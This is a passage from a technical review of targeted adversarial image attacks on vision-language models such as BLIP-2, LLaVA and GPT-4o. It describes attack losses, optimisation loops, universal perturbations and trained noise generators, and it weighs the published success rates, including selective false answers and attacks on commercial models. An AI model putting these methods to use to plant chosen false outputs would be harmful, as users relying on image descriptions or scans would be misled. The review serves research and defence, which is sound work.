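Sharing the encoder doesn't guarantee success either. MiniGPT-4 has the same encoder and Q-Former as BLIP-2, yet the attack succeeded less than a third as often on it. The difference must come from the parts after the Q-Former or from the scoring. MiniGPT-4 uses the language model Vicuna, while the tested BLIP-2 uses Flan-T5-XXL and tends to answer in one short sentence. A longer answer contains more details that can contradict the target text, which may have lowered MiniGPT-4's success rate.

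InstructTA's advantage over the best baseline was 29% on InstructBLIP, 28% on MiniGPT-4 and 25% on BLIP-2, and with 1,000 images these figures are too close to tell apart. The InstructBLIP result fits the theory behind the method least well. InstructBLIP's connector reads the question, and the surrogate copies that connector, so features that depend on the question should have helped most there. Adding the Q-Former's features to the loss clearly helped, but the comparison gives no evidence that it helped by matching the user's question.

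### What the paraphrases added

Wang and colleagues present the varied instructions as a main contribution and write that these "substantially" improve transfer across instructions and models. To test this, they removed parts of the method and attacked BLIP-2 again.

| Loss | One instruction | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-aware distance only | 32.4% | 47.2% |
| Instruction-aware distance and MF-it | 50.4% | 51.9% |

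Paraphrasing adds 14.8 percentage points when the instruction-aware distance is the only term in the loss. In the complete method, going from one instruction to ten adds 1.5 points. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 1.6\%$$

The gain is therefore about one standard error, and chance alone could produce it. The comparison may be somewhat more precise than this because both runs used the same photographs, but calculating how much more precise would require knowing which images changed from failure to success.

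On BLIP-2, the best baseline reached 41.4%, and InstructTA with a single guessed question reached 50.4%. Adding paraphrases of the question increased InstructTA's advantage from 9 points to 10.5. Most of the benefit comes from combining the two terms of the loss.

The 2023 version couldn't show this because its ablation had no run that combined MF-it with a single question. It reported 44.8% for the instruction-aware distance with one question, 62.4% with paraphrases, and 65.2% with both paraphrases and MF-it. Adding the parts in that order makes the paraphrases seem responsible for most of the improvement.

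Paraphrasing also helped surprisingly much against BLIP-2, whose connector does not use the question. One explanation is that each instruction turns the surrogate's Q-Former into a slightly different model, so an image tuned over ten instructions has to work on ten similar surrogates. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists using several surrogates and randomly changing the input among the standard ways to improve transfer. If so, the variety of the instructions matters more than their meaning, and most of that variety is redundant with MF-it because a second loss already prevents the image from fitting one surrogate too closely.

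Replacing the ten paraphrases with ten unrelated sentences would test this. If the success rate stayed the same, guessing the user's question would contribute little to it. The ablation would also be more informative on InstructBLIP, where the wording directly affects the image features. For now, the evidence supports the claim that paraphrasing improves a weak version of the attack, but not that it drives the transfer of the complete version.

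### Larger budgets and wrong pictures

The 2023 version gives success rates on BLIP-2 for five perturbation budgets.

| Budget (epsilon) | ASR on BLIP-2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.4% |
| 4 | 45.0% |
| 8 | 65.2% |
| 16 | 74.6% |
| 64 | 74.0% |

In one published example, the original image shows a dog, and the target text describes a wooden table covered in cakes and donuts. With the smallest budgets, BLIP-2 mixed the two scenes, describing a dog sitting on a table with a donut or a dog in a tuxedo in front of a table of donuts. With larger budgets, it described only the table of food.

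The success rate stops rising beyond a perturbation budget of 16. At a budget of 64, a quarter of the attacks still fail, even though each pixel value can move by a quarter of the full scale in either direction. A larger budget evidently doesn't fix these failures. The surrogate model may differ too much from the victim, or the attack may have aimed at the wrong target.

Stable Diffusion drew the giraffe scene with the wrong number of giraffes and no woman, so extra steps or a larger budget would only have brought the photograph closer to the wrong picture. MF-it avoids this problem because it uses no target picture, but it fails in other ways. In a case from 2023, BLIP-2's answer to an MF-it image combined "a man and a woman" from the original photograph with "elephants in a zoo" from the target text.

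### Eleven ways to ask for a description

Wang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as producing the target text "regardless of the instruction used at inference time", but their 11 test instructions cover a much narrower range. All of them are requests to say what is in the picture, such as "What does this picture represent?", "Provide a description of the image below" and "Compose an elaborate depiction of the presented picture." None is a question about a colour, a number or a position. Some call for a longer answer than others, but the same target text would be an acceptable answer to every one.

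Another test shuffled the instructions, so the victim model usually received a different instruction from the one GPT-4V had answered. On BLIP-2, InstructTA succeeded 561 times, while MF-it and MF-ii succeeded 419 times each. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack transfers across instructions. But InstructTA succeeded 519 times in the main test, and a harder test should have lowered that count. All 11 instructions ask for a description, so the shuffled test mainly confirms that the exact wording makes little difference to BLIP-2.

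In the same test, InstructTA led MF-it by a third in judged successes but only slightly in similarity to the target texts. The average similarity between BLIP-2's answers and the target texts, measured with CLIP's text encoders, was 0.582 for InstructTA, 0.556 for MF-it and 0.299 for unaltered photographs. The yes-or-no judgement magnifies small differences, probably because many answers lie close to the line between a match and a failure, where one more correct detail is enough.

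The 2023 version did include questions that need more than a description, such as "What might be the man's intention in the kitchen?" InstructTA again did best, but even unaltered photographs appeared to succeed on these questions. Some of the questions reveal the target. A model asked why a vandalised stop sign on a school bus might cause concern can write about road safety without using the image, and its answer will resemble the target text. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the altered image from that of the question.

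The main tests also use general photographs and requests rather than examples of the harms that motivate the experiments. It is still unclear how well the attack would produce a chosen false report from a medical scan.

### Does the attacker know the encoder?

Other research gives some support to Wang and colleagues' argument that companies often publish which vision encoder they use. Mei and colleagues note that developers have paired the same kind of vision encoder with language models as different as Vicuna, Yi-LLM and DeepSeek-LLM. *VEAttack* (2025) also assumes access to the encoder alone.

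Fireworks.ai's *FireLLaVA* (2024) announces a version of LLaVA that companies may use commercially. Its developers replaced the training material that GPT-4 had written with text from an open model. FireLLaVA is a weaker example than it first appears because its finished weights are public, so an attacker can download the language model along with the encoder and doesn't need a gray-box attack. It would fit the gray-box setting better if a company trained it further in private, left the encoder unchanged and added its own instructions.

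Even with a public model, an outsider can get the encoder wrong. In Hugging Face's *How can the model be commercial, if it is using OpenAI CLIP?*, a public discussion of FireLLaVA's licence, a user concluded from the configuration file that the model used CLIP's ViT-B/32. One of the developers replied that it used ViT-L/14, in the version for 336-by-336-pixel images. The mistake would matter to an attacker, for whom knowing only that a company uses CLIP isn't enough. In the 2023 tests, images made with ViT-B/32 had almost no effect on models with a different encoder.

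Using the correct encoder doesn't guarantee success either. LLaVA-1.5 has the same encoder as FireLLaVA, but InstructTA succeeded against it on only 41 of 1,000 images, even though the attack's text term had access to that encoder. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) says that images made in this way generalise well enough to attack other models with the same encoder. For targeted attacks, the InstructTA results support this for BLIP-2 and to some extent for InstructBLIP, but hardly for LLaVA-1.5.

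Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of success. Mei and colleagues observe that gray-box attacks typically push an image's features away from the original's, which is enough to cause some wrong answer. They put the usual budget for such attacks at 2. In 2023, InstructTA with that budget made BLIP-2 give the attacker's chosen answer in only 15.4% of cases.

All six victim models date from 2023. The attack succeeded more often against the three with Q-Formers like the surrogate's. For those three, the attacker can copy most of the path from the image to the language model.

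## Does one image work whatever question is asked?

The main InstructTA tests used only instructions to describe the image. Someone who uploads the beach photograph might instead ask how many people are in it or what breed the dog is. An attack could still succeed in two ways. The model might give the same fixed text every time, even where it makes no sense as an answer. Or it might answer each question as if the image showed a table of pastries, and so report no people and no dog. Most of the evidence concerns the first kind, which is easier to score.

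### Optimising against a moving question

In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied the fixed-text case with a white-box attack called CroPA (Cross-Prompt Attack). The attacker has full access to the victim model, including its language model, and can compute how each pixel affects the probability of the target text. The usual target was the word "unknown", which VLMs seldom give as an answer.

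The simplest version of the attack tunes the image on one instruction. A stronger version takes ten instructions in turn, much as InstructTA does with its paraphrases. CroPA adds an opponent to this. It learns a small change to the instruction's vectors that makes the target text less likely, while the pixels change to make it more likely:

$$\min_{\delta_v}\,\max_{\delta_t}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta_v,\;p+\delta_t),\,y_t\big)$$

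Here $\delta_v$ is the change to the image, within the perturbation budget, and $\delta_t$ is the change to the instruction's vectors. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the target text $y_t$ becomes more probable. At each iteration, the algorithm picks an instruction at random and updates the pixels with one PGD step. Every few iterations, it also changes the instruction's vectors to raise the loss. It discards $\delta_t$ at the end, so the user's question reaches the victim model unaltered.

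The instruction updates, which work against the image, must not be too strong. In a variant that updated the instruction as often as the image, a large step size for the instruction stopped the optimisation from converging. Updating the instruction less often made larger steps workable.

When Luo and colleagues converted the altered vectors back to the nearest words, they got the original instruction, so the changes don't amount to a rewording. They conclude that no list of written instructions could cover the same range of vectors. Their direct evidence of wider coverage is a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, which can distort distances, but the results with longer lists of instructions also suggest that the coverage is wider.

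### The average question and the worst one

The altered image with the smallest average distance from the target across likely instructions may not be the one with the smallest worst-case distance. The table gives the distances for two altered images under three instructions.

| | First | Second | Third | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Image C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.7 |

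An attack that minimises the average distance picks image C, and one that minimises the largest distance picks image B. The better choice for the attacker depends on how small the distance has to be. If the victim gives the target answer at any distance below 0.4, B works under all three instructions and C under only two. If the distance has to be below 0.2, B never works, while C still works under two. Minimising the largest distance therefore helps only when the attack is strong enough to bring the distance below the threshold under every instruction.

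CroPA falls between these two approaches. Its formula contains a single instruction, but the algorithm draws from a list of $k$ instructions with equal probability. Written out, the objective is roughly

$$\min_{\delta_v}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\,\max_{\delta_i}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta_v,\;p_i+\delta_i),\,y_t\big)$$

CroPA takes the maximum over small changes to each listed instruction, but it still averages the results over the list. It could therefore still select image C, despite C's failure on the third instruction. It would switch to B only if small changes to the first two instructions worsened C's good results enough. For example, if those changes raised C's distances from 0.05 to 0.2 and left B's unchanged, C's average would be 0.37, which is higher than B's.

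The published success rates are averages too, so a rate of 92% doesn't mean that 92% of the images work whatever the question is. Luo and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts, and do not report how many images produced the target text under every question. If an image had a 92% chance of succeeding on each question, independently of the others, it would succeed on all of ten questions only 43% of the time ($0.92^{10}$). Results for the same image are probably correlated, which would make the true share of images that succeed on all ten higher.

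### How well a fixed text held up

The tests used a perturbation budget of 16, twice InstructTA's, and counted only exact matches with the target text. The questions ranged much more widely than InstructTA's, from "Are there any ladders in the image?" to requests for a one-word label. The success rates below are for OpenFlamingo-9B, an open version of the VLM Flamingo, with the target "unknown".

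| Type of instruction | Tuned on one instruction | Tuned on ten | CroPA, ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 24% | 67% | 92% |
| Questions about the particular image | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| Classification | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Captioning | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| Average | 22% | 62% | 74% |

Going from one instruction to ten added 40 points, and the opponent added another 12. The opponent helped a lot on general questions but hardly at all on captions. This may be partly because "unknown" is a natural reply to a question but an odd caption. That can't be the full explanation, because CroPA reached 84% on captions when the victim was BLIP-2.

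Adding more instructions soon stopped helping the plain averaging attack. On BLIP-2, its success rate rose from 34% with one instruction to 71% with ten, then stayed at about 70% with 50 or 100. CroPA's rose from 60% with one instruction to 86% with ten and 92% with 100. With one instruction, CroPA did about as well as averaging did with five. InstructTA computes its images differently, but these results suggest that a longer list of paraphrases wouldn't help it much either.

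CroPA loses much of its advantage at the smaller budget of 8 that InstructTA uses. Its success rate on OpenFlamingo averaged 45% at that budget, compared with 39% for plain averaging, and only 3% of its images succeeded on captions.

Success also depended on the target text, in ways that are hard to predict. At the usual budget, CroPA reached 87% with "metaphor" but only 55% with "not sure", even though a VLM would more plausibly write "not sure". Length doesn't explain the differences, since "I need a new phone" reached 79% and "I cannot answer" only 45%. All of these targets are shorter than the descriptions that InstructTA tries to produce.

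Images that produced the target text across different questions rarely did so on a different model. Images computed on BLIP-2 produced the target text on InstructBLIP in 8% of cases, and images computed on InstructBLIP did so on BLIP-2 in 6%. The rate was close to zero between models with very different architectures. This is unsurprising, since CroPA follows the gradient through one language model, and nothing in that process favors changes that also work on another.

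### What the reproduction confirmed and changed

In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with the original code, which they had to repair for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. On OpenFlamingo, CroPA averaged 77% (74% in the original paper) and plain averaging reached 61% (62% in the original). They also confirmed that CroPA leads for different target texts, numbers of instructions and run lengths, and when the user supplies two example images with the question.

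The results for captions were less stable. With two example images, the original CroPA produced the target text on 26% of caption requests, and the reproduction on 3%. For the target "not sure", without example images, the figures were 17% and 0.1%. Average success over all tasks rose with more steps, as in the original, but success on individual tasks went up and down. The reproduction therefore supports the overall ranking of the methods well, but not the figures for single tasks.

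CroPA also takes a lot of computation. Mittal and colleagues needed more than six hours to compute 50 images on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory, or over seven minutes per image. In the settings for their extended versions, a run with ten instructions updates the instruction vectors to counteract the image changes only ten times, all within the first 300 of about 1,700 steps. The remaining steps optimize the image against instructions that no longer change.

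Mittal and colleagues then tried to improve the attack. One change was to give it a better starting point. Stable Diffusion XL generates an image from the target text, and PGD first moves the photograph's encoder features towards those of the generated image, as in MF-ii. On BLIP-2, this added between 6 and 8 points for the targets "bomb", "very good" and "too late". The paper reports gains of 13 and 15 points for "unknown" and "I am sorry", but its BLIP-2 baselines for these two targets match its Flamingo results to four decimal places. This is probably a copying error, so the smaller gains are the safer estimate.

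The other change acts inside the vision encoder, whose attention layers pass information between image squares as "value vectors". An extra loss term pulls the photograph's value vectors towards those of the target picture. For the target "bomb", this raised the success rate from 84% to 97% on BLIP-2 and from 82% to 93% on OpenFlamingo.

It also improved transfer, but by a weaker measure. Mittal and colleagues counted an image as successful if the second model gave any incorrect answer.

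| Computed on | Tested on | CroPA | CroPA with value vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | 50.7% | 68.5% |
| InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | 22.9% | 49.0% |
| BLIP-2 | LLaVA | 30.4% | 53.3% |
| BLIP-2 | OpenFlamingo | 14.4% | 23.4% |
| OpenFlamingo | BLIP-2 | 3.4% | 10.1% |

The 50.7% in the first row doesn't contradict the 8% from 2024, because the 2024 figure required the exact target text. Mittal and colleagues argue that targeted rates are hard to compare across models that combine images and text in different ways. That is a fair reason to report untargeted rates as well, but without targeted rates it is unclear whether the value vectors help an attacker who wants a particular answer. The last row is also doubtful, because an appendix table gives 0% for the same pair of models.

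### Changing one answer and keeping the others

An attacker may want to change only some of a model's answers. For example, they might want it to misreport the colour of a coat but still describe the street correctly, since an absurd description of the whole scene would arouse suspicion. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* attempts this kind of selective change with the Intermediate Projector Guided Attack (IPGA), which works on the Q-Former's 32 output vectors.

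The surrogate consists of the victim's vision encoder and a Q-Former that has completed only the first of its two training stages. By then it has learned to relate images to text but has not yet adapted to a particular language model. The paper argues that this makes the resulting images less dependent on any one language model. Its experiments compare IPGA with attacks on encoders, but not with the same attack on a fully trained Q-Former, so they don't show how much using the earlier stage helps.

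IPGA reuses the three tasks from that first stage as losses. The contrastive loss finds the output vector $q_i$ that is closest to the vector $e_t$ of the target text and moves it closer still:

$$s_t = \max_{i}\,\cos(q_i,\,e_t)$$

The generation loss makes the Q-Former's own text component more likely to write the target text from the image. The matching loss makes a small classifier more likely to accept the image and the target text as a pair. All three losses also push the image away from its original caption. In tests of the separate losses, the generation loss contributed most.

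For changes to part of a scene, a variant called IPGA-R adds a restraint. It ranks the 32 output vectors by their similarity to the target text, lets the top three change freely and penalises changes in the other 29:

$$\mathcal{L}_{res} = \sum_{i \in R}\,\lVert q_i^{adv} - q_i^{clean}\rVert_2^2$$

The set $R$ contains those 29 vectors, and the superscripts mark the altered and the original image. In one example, the attack changes a brown house to red in a picture of a boy in a snowsuit. The highest similarity between any output vector and "red" rises from 0.18 to 0.36, while the similarity to "snowsuit" stays about the same.

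The main test used 1,065 images from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Each image came with a target question, for which GPT-4o had invented a false answer, and an unrelated question about another part of the image. The table shows how often the model gave the false answer and how often it still answered the unrelated question correctly. Chain of Attack, an encoder-based method, had the highest success rate among the earlier attacks.

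| Victim | False answer, Chain of Attack | False answer, IPGA-R | Unrelated answer correct, Chain of Attack | Unrelated answer correct, IPGA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 81.7% | 83.3% | 60.9% | 85.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 76.8% | 85.8% | 70.1% | 86.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.7% | 66.9% | 65.8% | 74.2% |
| LLaVA | 61.2% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (72B) | 51.6% | 52.4% | 74.0% | 83.4% |

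On most victim models, IPGA-R produces the false answer only slightly more often than Chain of Attack, but it damages the unrelated answer much less. This advantage also holds on LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, which have no Q-Former. The changes must therefore act through the encoder features that all these models use, with the Q-Former guiding which features to alter.

Against the open models, this attack is gray-box in the sense used for InstructTA, because the surrogate shares each victim's encoder, though the paper calls it black-box. It succeeded much less often against commercial models, whose encoders are unknown. On 500 images, IPGA-R made GPT-4 give the false answer in 16.6% of cases and Gemini 2.5 in 8.2%, compared with 10.4% and 6.2% for MF-it.

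The IPGA experiments don't include InstructTA as a baseline, and the published figures aren't comparable because the two papers use different target texts, numbers of steps and scoring rules. When asked "what is the content of this image?", BLIP-2 gave the target description for 87.4% of IPGA's images and 51.9% of InstructTA's. But the IPGA test is evidently the easier one, since MF-ii reached 69.3% on it, while the best baseline in the InstructTA experiments reached 41.4%.

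The experiments also used only one target question per image, in one phrasing, so they don't show whether the model would still get the coat's colour wrong if the user asked about it differently.

### Varying the connector

The attacker may also be uncertain about the victim's connector. *Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack* (2025) presents DynVLA, which varies how the surrogate aligns image features with language while PGD adjusts the pixels. An image that works under only one exact alignment will keep failing during optimisation, so PGD has to find changes that survive the variation. CroPA relies on similar reasoning but varies the instruction instead. Older methods vary the pixels, for instance by resizing the image, which was less effective in the paper's experiments.

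The paper tested a wider variety of victim models than InstructTA did. It tried images computed on InstructBLIP against Gemini and three open models with other encoders and connectors (InternVL, Qwen-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision), and reports clear gains over its baseline attack on all four. To attack LLaVA, it used LLaVA models as surrogates too, because LLaVA takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and the other surrogates take 224 by 224. The LLaVA results are therefore weaker evidence that the attack transfers between different designs.

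### Wrong answers and chosen answers

There is less evidence for the second kind of success, in which a model answers every question as if it saw the target scene. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from O-Attack, which computes images on several CLIP encoders. Six commercial models responded to a single altered image as if it showed a market scene, both when asked to describe it and when asked questions about it.

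The example shows that one image can carry a target scene across several models and questions, but not how often this happens.

A direct test would put the same questions to the model about the altered photograph and the real target picture, then count how often the answers agree, after allowing for chance. Measuring how far accuracy falls on a large set of questions wouldn't settle the matter, because it counts all wrong answers alike. If the dog in the photograph is brown and the model answers "white", the answer counts as wrong whether the model took the colour from the target scene or made an unrelated mistake. Even a model that answered entirely from the target scene would get some questions right by chance, especially yes-or-no questions.

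## Can a trained generator replace optimisation image by image?

InstructTA, CroPA and IPGA all run an optimisation loop for every picture. A trained generator instead does most of the computation during training, when it learns from millions of pictures how to produce perturbations. It then outputs a perturbation for a new target in a single pass, without computing a gradient.

For a photograph $x$ and a target picture $x_t$, per-image optimisation solves

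$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\;x_t)$$

again for every pair. A generator $G$ with weights $\theta$ solves one large problem over many pairs:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,x_t}\;\mathcal{L}\big(x+G_\theta(x_t),\;x_t\big)$$

After training, the generator predicts the perturbation for a new target as $G_{\theta^*}(x_t)$. The drawback is that it makes this prediction only once, whereas PGD can correct a pattern that works badly on a particular photograph.

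### How AnyAttack learns to make noise

*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) builds such a generator from a frozen CLIP encoder (ViT-B/32) and a trained decoder. The encoder turns the target picture into 512 numbers, and the decoder turns those into a noise value for each colour channel of every pixel, which makes 150,528 values for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

The training pictures come from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. Given a picture of pastries, for example, the decoder produces noise from that picture's features, and the algorithm adds the noise to an unrelated picture, such as one of a dog. The loss is low if the encoder's features for the altered dog picture match those for the pastry picture. The paper calls this training self-supervised because each picture serves as its own target, so it needs no captions or labels.

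The algorithm adds each noise pattern to five different pictures per batch. The decoder never receives the picture that will carry its noise, so it has to produce patterns that work on almost any picture.

With $z_i$ for the features of target picture $i$ and $z_i^{adv}$ for those of the picture carrying its noise, the loss over a batch of $n$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{pre} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_i^{adv}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{z_i\cdot z_j^{adv}/\tau}}$$

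This is half of CLIP's training loss, with noisy pictures in place of texts. The picture carrying noise made for the pastries has to be closer to the pastries than any other noisy picture in the batch is, so a vague resemblance to food isn't enough.

The temperature $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.07 over the first 10,000 steps. Suppose the right match has a similarity of 0.5 and a wrong one has 0.3. The right match counts about 1.2 times as much as the wrong one at a temperature of 1 ($e^{0.2}$), and about 17 times as much at 0.07. Training therefore starts with weak distinctions and later concentrates on the wrong matches with the highest similarity.

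Pre-training took 520,000 steps on three graphics processors, each processing 600 pictures per step. That is about 940 million pictures, more than twice the size of the collection. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the decoder for 20 passes over a smaller dataset, such as COCO. During fine-tuning they could add two auxiliary encoders trained on ImageNet, in which case the noise had to work on three encoders instead of one.

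None of the attacks in this section instruction-tunes a model to produce image perturbations. AnyAttack's decoder, for example, takes an image's features as input, not a written instruction. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) notes that researchers have trained language models to write red-team prompts (inputs that probe another model for weaknesses). Those models output text, not image perturbations.

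### What the generator achieved in its own tests

Zhang and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 16 and compared AnyAttack with MF-it, MF-ii and two attacks they had adapted from image classifiers. The table gives the best earlier result on each test. Higher numbers mean the model treated the altered picture more like the target.

| Test | Best earlier attack | AnyAttack, one encoder | AnyAttack, three encoders |
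|---|---|---|---|
| Finding matching captions and images, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.9 | 26.2 | 35.9 |
| Finding matching captions and images, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 33.7 |
| Judging whether a statement fits the image | 24.8 | 17.5 | 44.8 |
| Captions by InstructBLIP | 11.8 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| Captions by BLIP-2 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| Captions by MiniGPT-4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

The first two rows give average recall in per cent, and the third gives accuracy. The caption rows use CIDEr, which measures word overlap with reference captions. Good captioning models score above 100, so even the best captions in the table were far from the target's.

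With a single encoder, the generator did worse than the best earlier attack on four of the six tests. Adding the auxiliary encoders made it do better on all four. Pre-training helped too, since a decoder trained from scratch on the smaller dataset did much worse. But the large training set alone didn't make the noise transfer well.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 100 target images on two commercial models. AnyAttack succeeded in 31% of cases on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini, compared with 5% and 28% for the best earlier attack. The researchers showed each model the altered image with the target's text, asked whether the text was highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant, and counted either of the first two answers as a success. This is a lenient test because the model doesn't have to mention the target unprompted, and a single shared object could make the text "partially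 relevant". Attacks can still fail it, though, as MF-it and MF-ii scored between 0% and 2%.

### Steering a diffusion model instead

Unlike attacks that train a generator, AdvDiffVLM involves no training. This attack, which Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) present in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, uses an existing diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise step by step. Alotaibi and Ahmed's classification also separates trained attack generators from frozen diffusion models that an attacker steers.

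AdvDiffVLM first adds some noise to the photograph and then lets the diffusion model remove it. At each step, four CLIP encoders compare the current picture with a target picture from Stable Diffusion, and the gradient of their similarity changes the direction of the denoising:

$$d_t = -\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(\hat{x}_t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} + s\,g_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta(\hat{x}_t)$ is the noise that the diffusion model predicts in the current picture $\hat{x}_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number that falls as the noise level rises. The gradient $g_t$ points towards the target, and $s$ sets its strength. (The paper's equations and its algorithm disagree on the signs. The signs used above remove noise and move the picture towards the target.) The algorithm also restores parts of the original photograph at each step, mostly in its important areas, so that the target's features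 don't collect in one place. It repeats the whole process ten times, starting each round from the previous result.

AdvDiffVLM has no fixed pixel budget. It clips each entry of the gradient $g_t$ to a small range, which limits the gradient's effect at each step but not the total change. On average, its pictures still look no worse than those from the strongest attacks with a budget of 16. Their LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.293, compared with 0.299 to 0.367 for those attacks. But Guo and colleagues found that without the restoring step, the pictures showed obvious features of the target. If a model mentions a skateboarder in such a picture, it may partly be describing features that are visible in it.

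The attack made BLIP-2 name the target's main object in 66.7% of cases, compared with 51.8% for the best baseline. On LLaVA-1.5 it succeeded in 91.2% of cases, compared with 4.1% for InstructTA. This gap is weak evidence about which method is better, because Guo and colleagues required only the main object instead of a matching description, and InstructTA had a budget of 8.

With only one surrogate encoder, AdvDiffVLM did slightly worse than one of the per-image baselines on BLIP-2 and LLaVA, so its advantage depends on using several. On commercial models it reached 37% on GPT-4V, 17% on Gemini, 26% on Copilot and 58% on ERNIE Bot, between 1 and 8 points more than the baseline. Each figure comes from 100 images, so chance alone can easily move it by 5 points.

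AdvDiffVLM took 139 seconds per image, while the strongest baselines took between 10 and 20 minutes, so Guo and colleagues could fairly call it efficient. A plain attack on several encoders took only 69 seconds but hardly transferred. AdvDiffVLM is still a form of per-image optimisation, because it takes another 139 seconds for each new image.

### One pattern for many photographs

A universal targeted perturbation is a single noise pattern that an attacker can add to any photograph to make models see the same target. It needs no network. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, compute one by optimising the same $\delta$ over $n$ photographs and $m$ surrogate encoders at once:

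$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}\big(f_i(x_j+\delta),\,f_i(x_t)\big)$$

Recent per-image attacks compare randomly cropped pieces of the photograph and the target. When the photograph also changes from step to step, the gradient becomes very noisy. Lu and colleagues' method, TarVRoM-Attack, therefore uses four views of the target at each stage, three of them random crops and one centred on the area with the highest encoder attention. The method also compares local features, giving more weight to parts of the photograph that already resemble something in the target, because forcing unrelated parts to match would mostly add noise.

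The third component is a better starting pattern, which the algorithm learns by practising on many targets. It adapts the current pattern $\delta_0$ briefly to each of several targets, averages the results to get $\bar\delta$, and moves part of the way towards that average:

$$\delta_0 \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta_0 + \eta(\bar\delta - \delta_0)\big)$$

Suppose the pattern's value at one pixel starts at 0, and adapting the pattern to each of four targets gives 8, 6, −2 and 4. The average is 4, so with $\eta = 0.5$ the new starting value is 2. Adaptation to a new target then starts from changes that have tended to help with other targets.

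The tests used 100 target images with a budget of 16. For each target, the algorithm optimised the pattern on 20 photographs, and Lu and colleagues then tested it on 30 new ones. The victim model captioned both the altered photograph and the target, and a language model scored how similar the captions were. A score above 0.3 counted as success. These are the results for GPT-4o.

| Attack | Photographs used in optimisation | New photographs |
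|---|---|---|
| M-Attack (per image) | 91.2% | 3.4% |
| FOA-Attack (per image) | 93.0% | 3.3% |
| Standard universal pattern | 66.7% | 38.0% |
| TarVRoM-Attack | 85.5% | 61.7% |
| AnyAttack | 6.2% | 6.1% |

Patterns that M-Attack and FOA-Attack fit to one photograph almost never work on another. TarVRoM-Attack's success rate falls by about a quarter on new photographs but remains far higher than that of the standard universal pattern. On Gemini 2.0, it reached 56.7% on new photographs, compared with 36.8% for the standard pattern. Its success rate on Claude was much lower, at 15.9%.

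The success rates overstate how precisely the attack controlled the answer. GPT-4o's captions contained at least one of three keywords for the target in 52.0% of cases, but all three in only 9.9%. The average similarity score was 0.27, below the threshold for success.

Using more photographs made the patterns work better on new ones. With two photographs, the success rate was 95.0% on those two but 9.0% on new ones. With ten, the rate on new photographs rose to 42.3%, and it was still rising at 20. The learned starting point added 9.7 points to the final result and saved a lot of computation, since 50 rounds with it (54.7%) did better than 300 rounds without it (52.0%).

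The results in AnyAttack's row fit how its decoder works. Lu and colleagues group it with the per-image attacks, but its noise depends only on the target, so every pattern it produces is universal. It therefore performs the same on familiar and new photographs.

### When does reuse pay off?

If per-image optimisation costs $c$ for each picture, $n$ pictures cost $nc$. A generator costs $C$ to train and a small amount $g$ for each picture, so it becomes cheaper when

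$$n > \frac{C}{c-g}$$

Nie and colleagues measured between 79 and 284 seconds per image for recent optimisation attacks on one graphics processor. At that speed, 1,000 images take between 22 and 79 hours. If, for illustration, each of AnyAttack's 520,000 pre-training steps took one second on its three processors, training would take as much processor time as optimising between about 5,500 and 20,000 images, ignoring differences in processor speed. Training a generator might therefore save time for a well-funded attacker producing images in bulk, but not for someone who wants to alter one medical scan.

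A universal pattern breaks even with per-image optimisation much sooner, but only for its own target. Lu and colleagues' published algorithm updates the pattern once per photograph and view in each round, so 300 rounds with 20 photographs and four views take 24,000 steps per target. A per-image attack with 300 steps per photograph would reach that total after 80 photographs. With the learned starting point and only 50 rounds, the break-even point drops to about 13 photographs, not counting the computation needed to learn that starting point.

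Optimising each image now takes more computation than it did. InstructTA uses 100 steps and one main surrogate. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 steps, five surrogate encoders and, at each step, five versions of the picture with different brightness and colour. That makes 7,500 encoder evaluations per image, each with a gradient. A trained generator would avoid all of these evaluations, provided its images worked.

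### Are the 2026 comparisons fair to generators?

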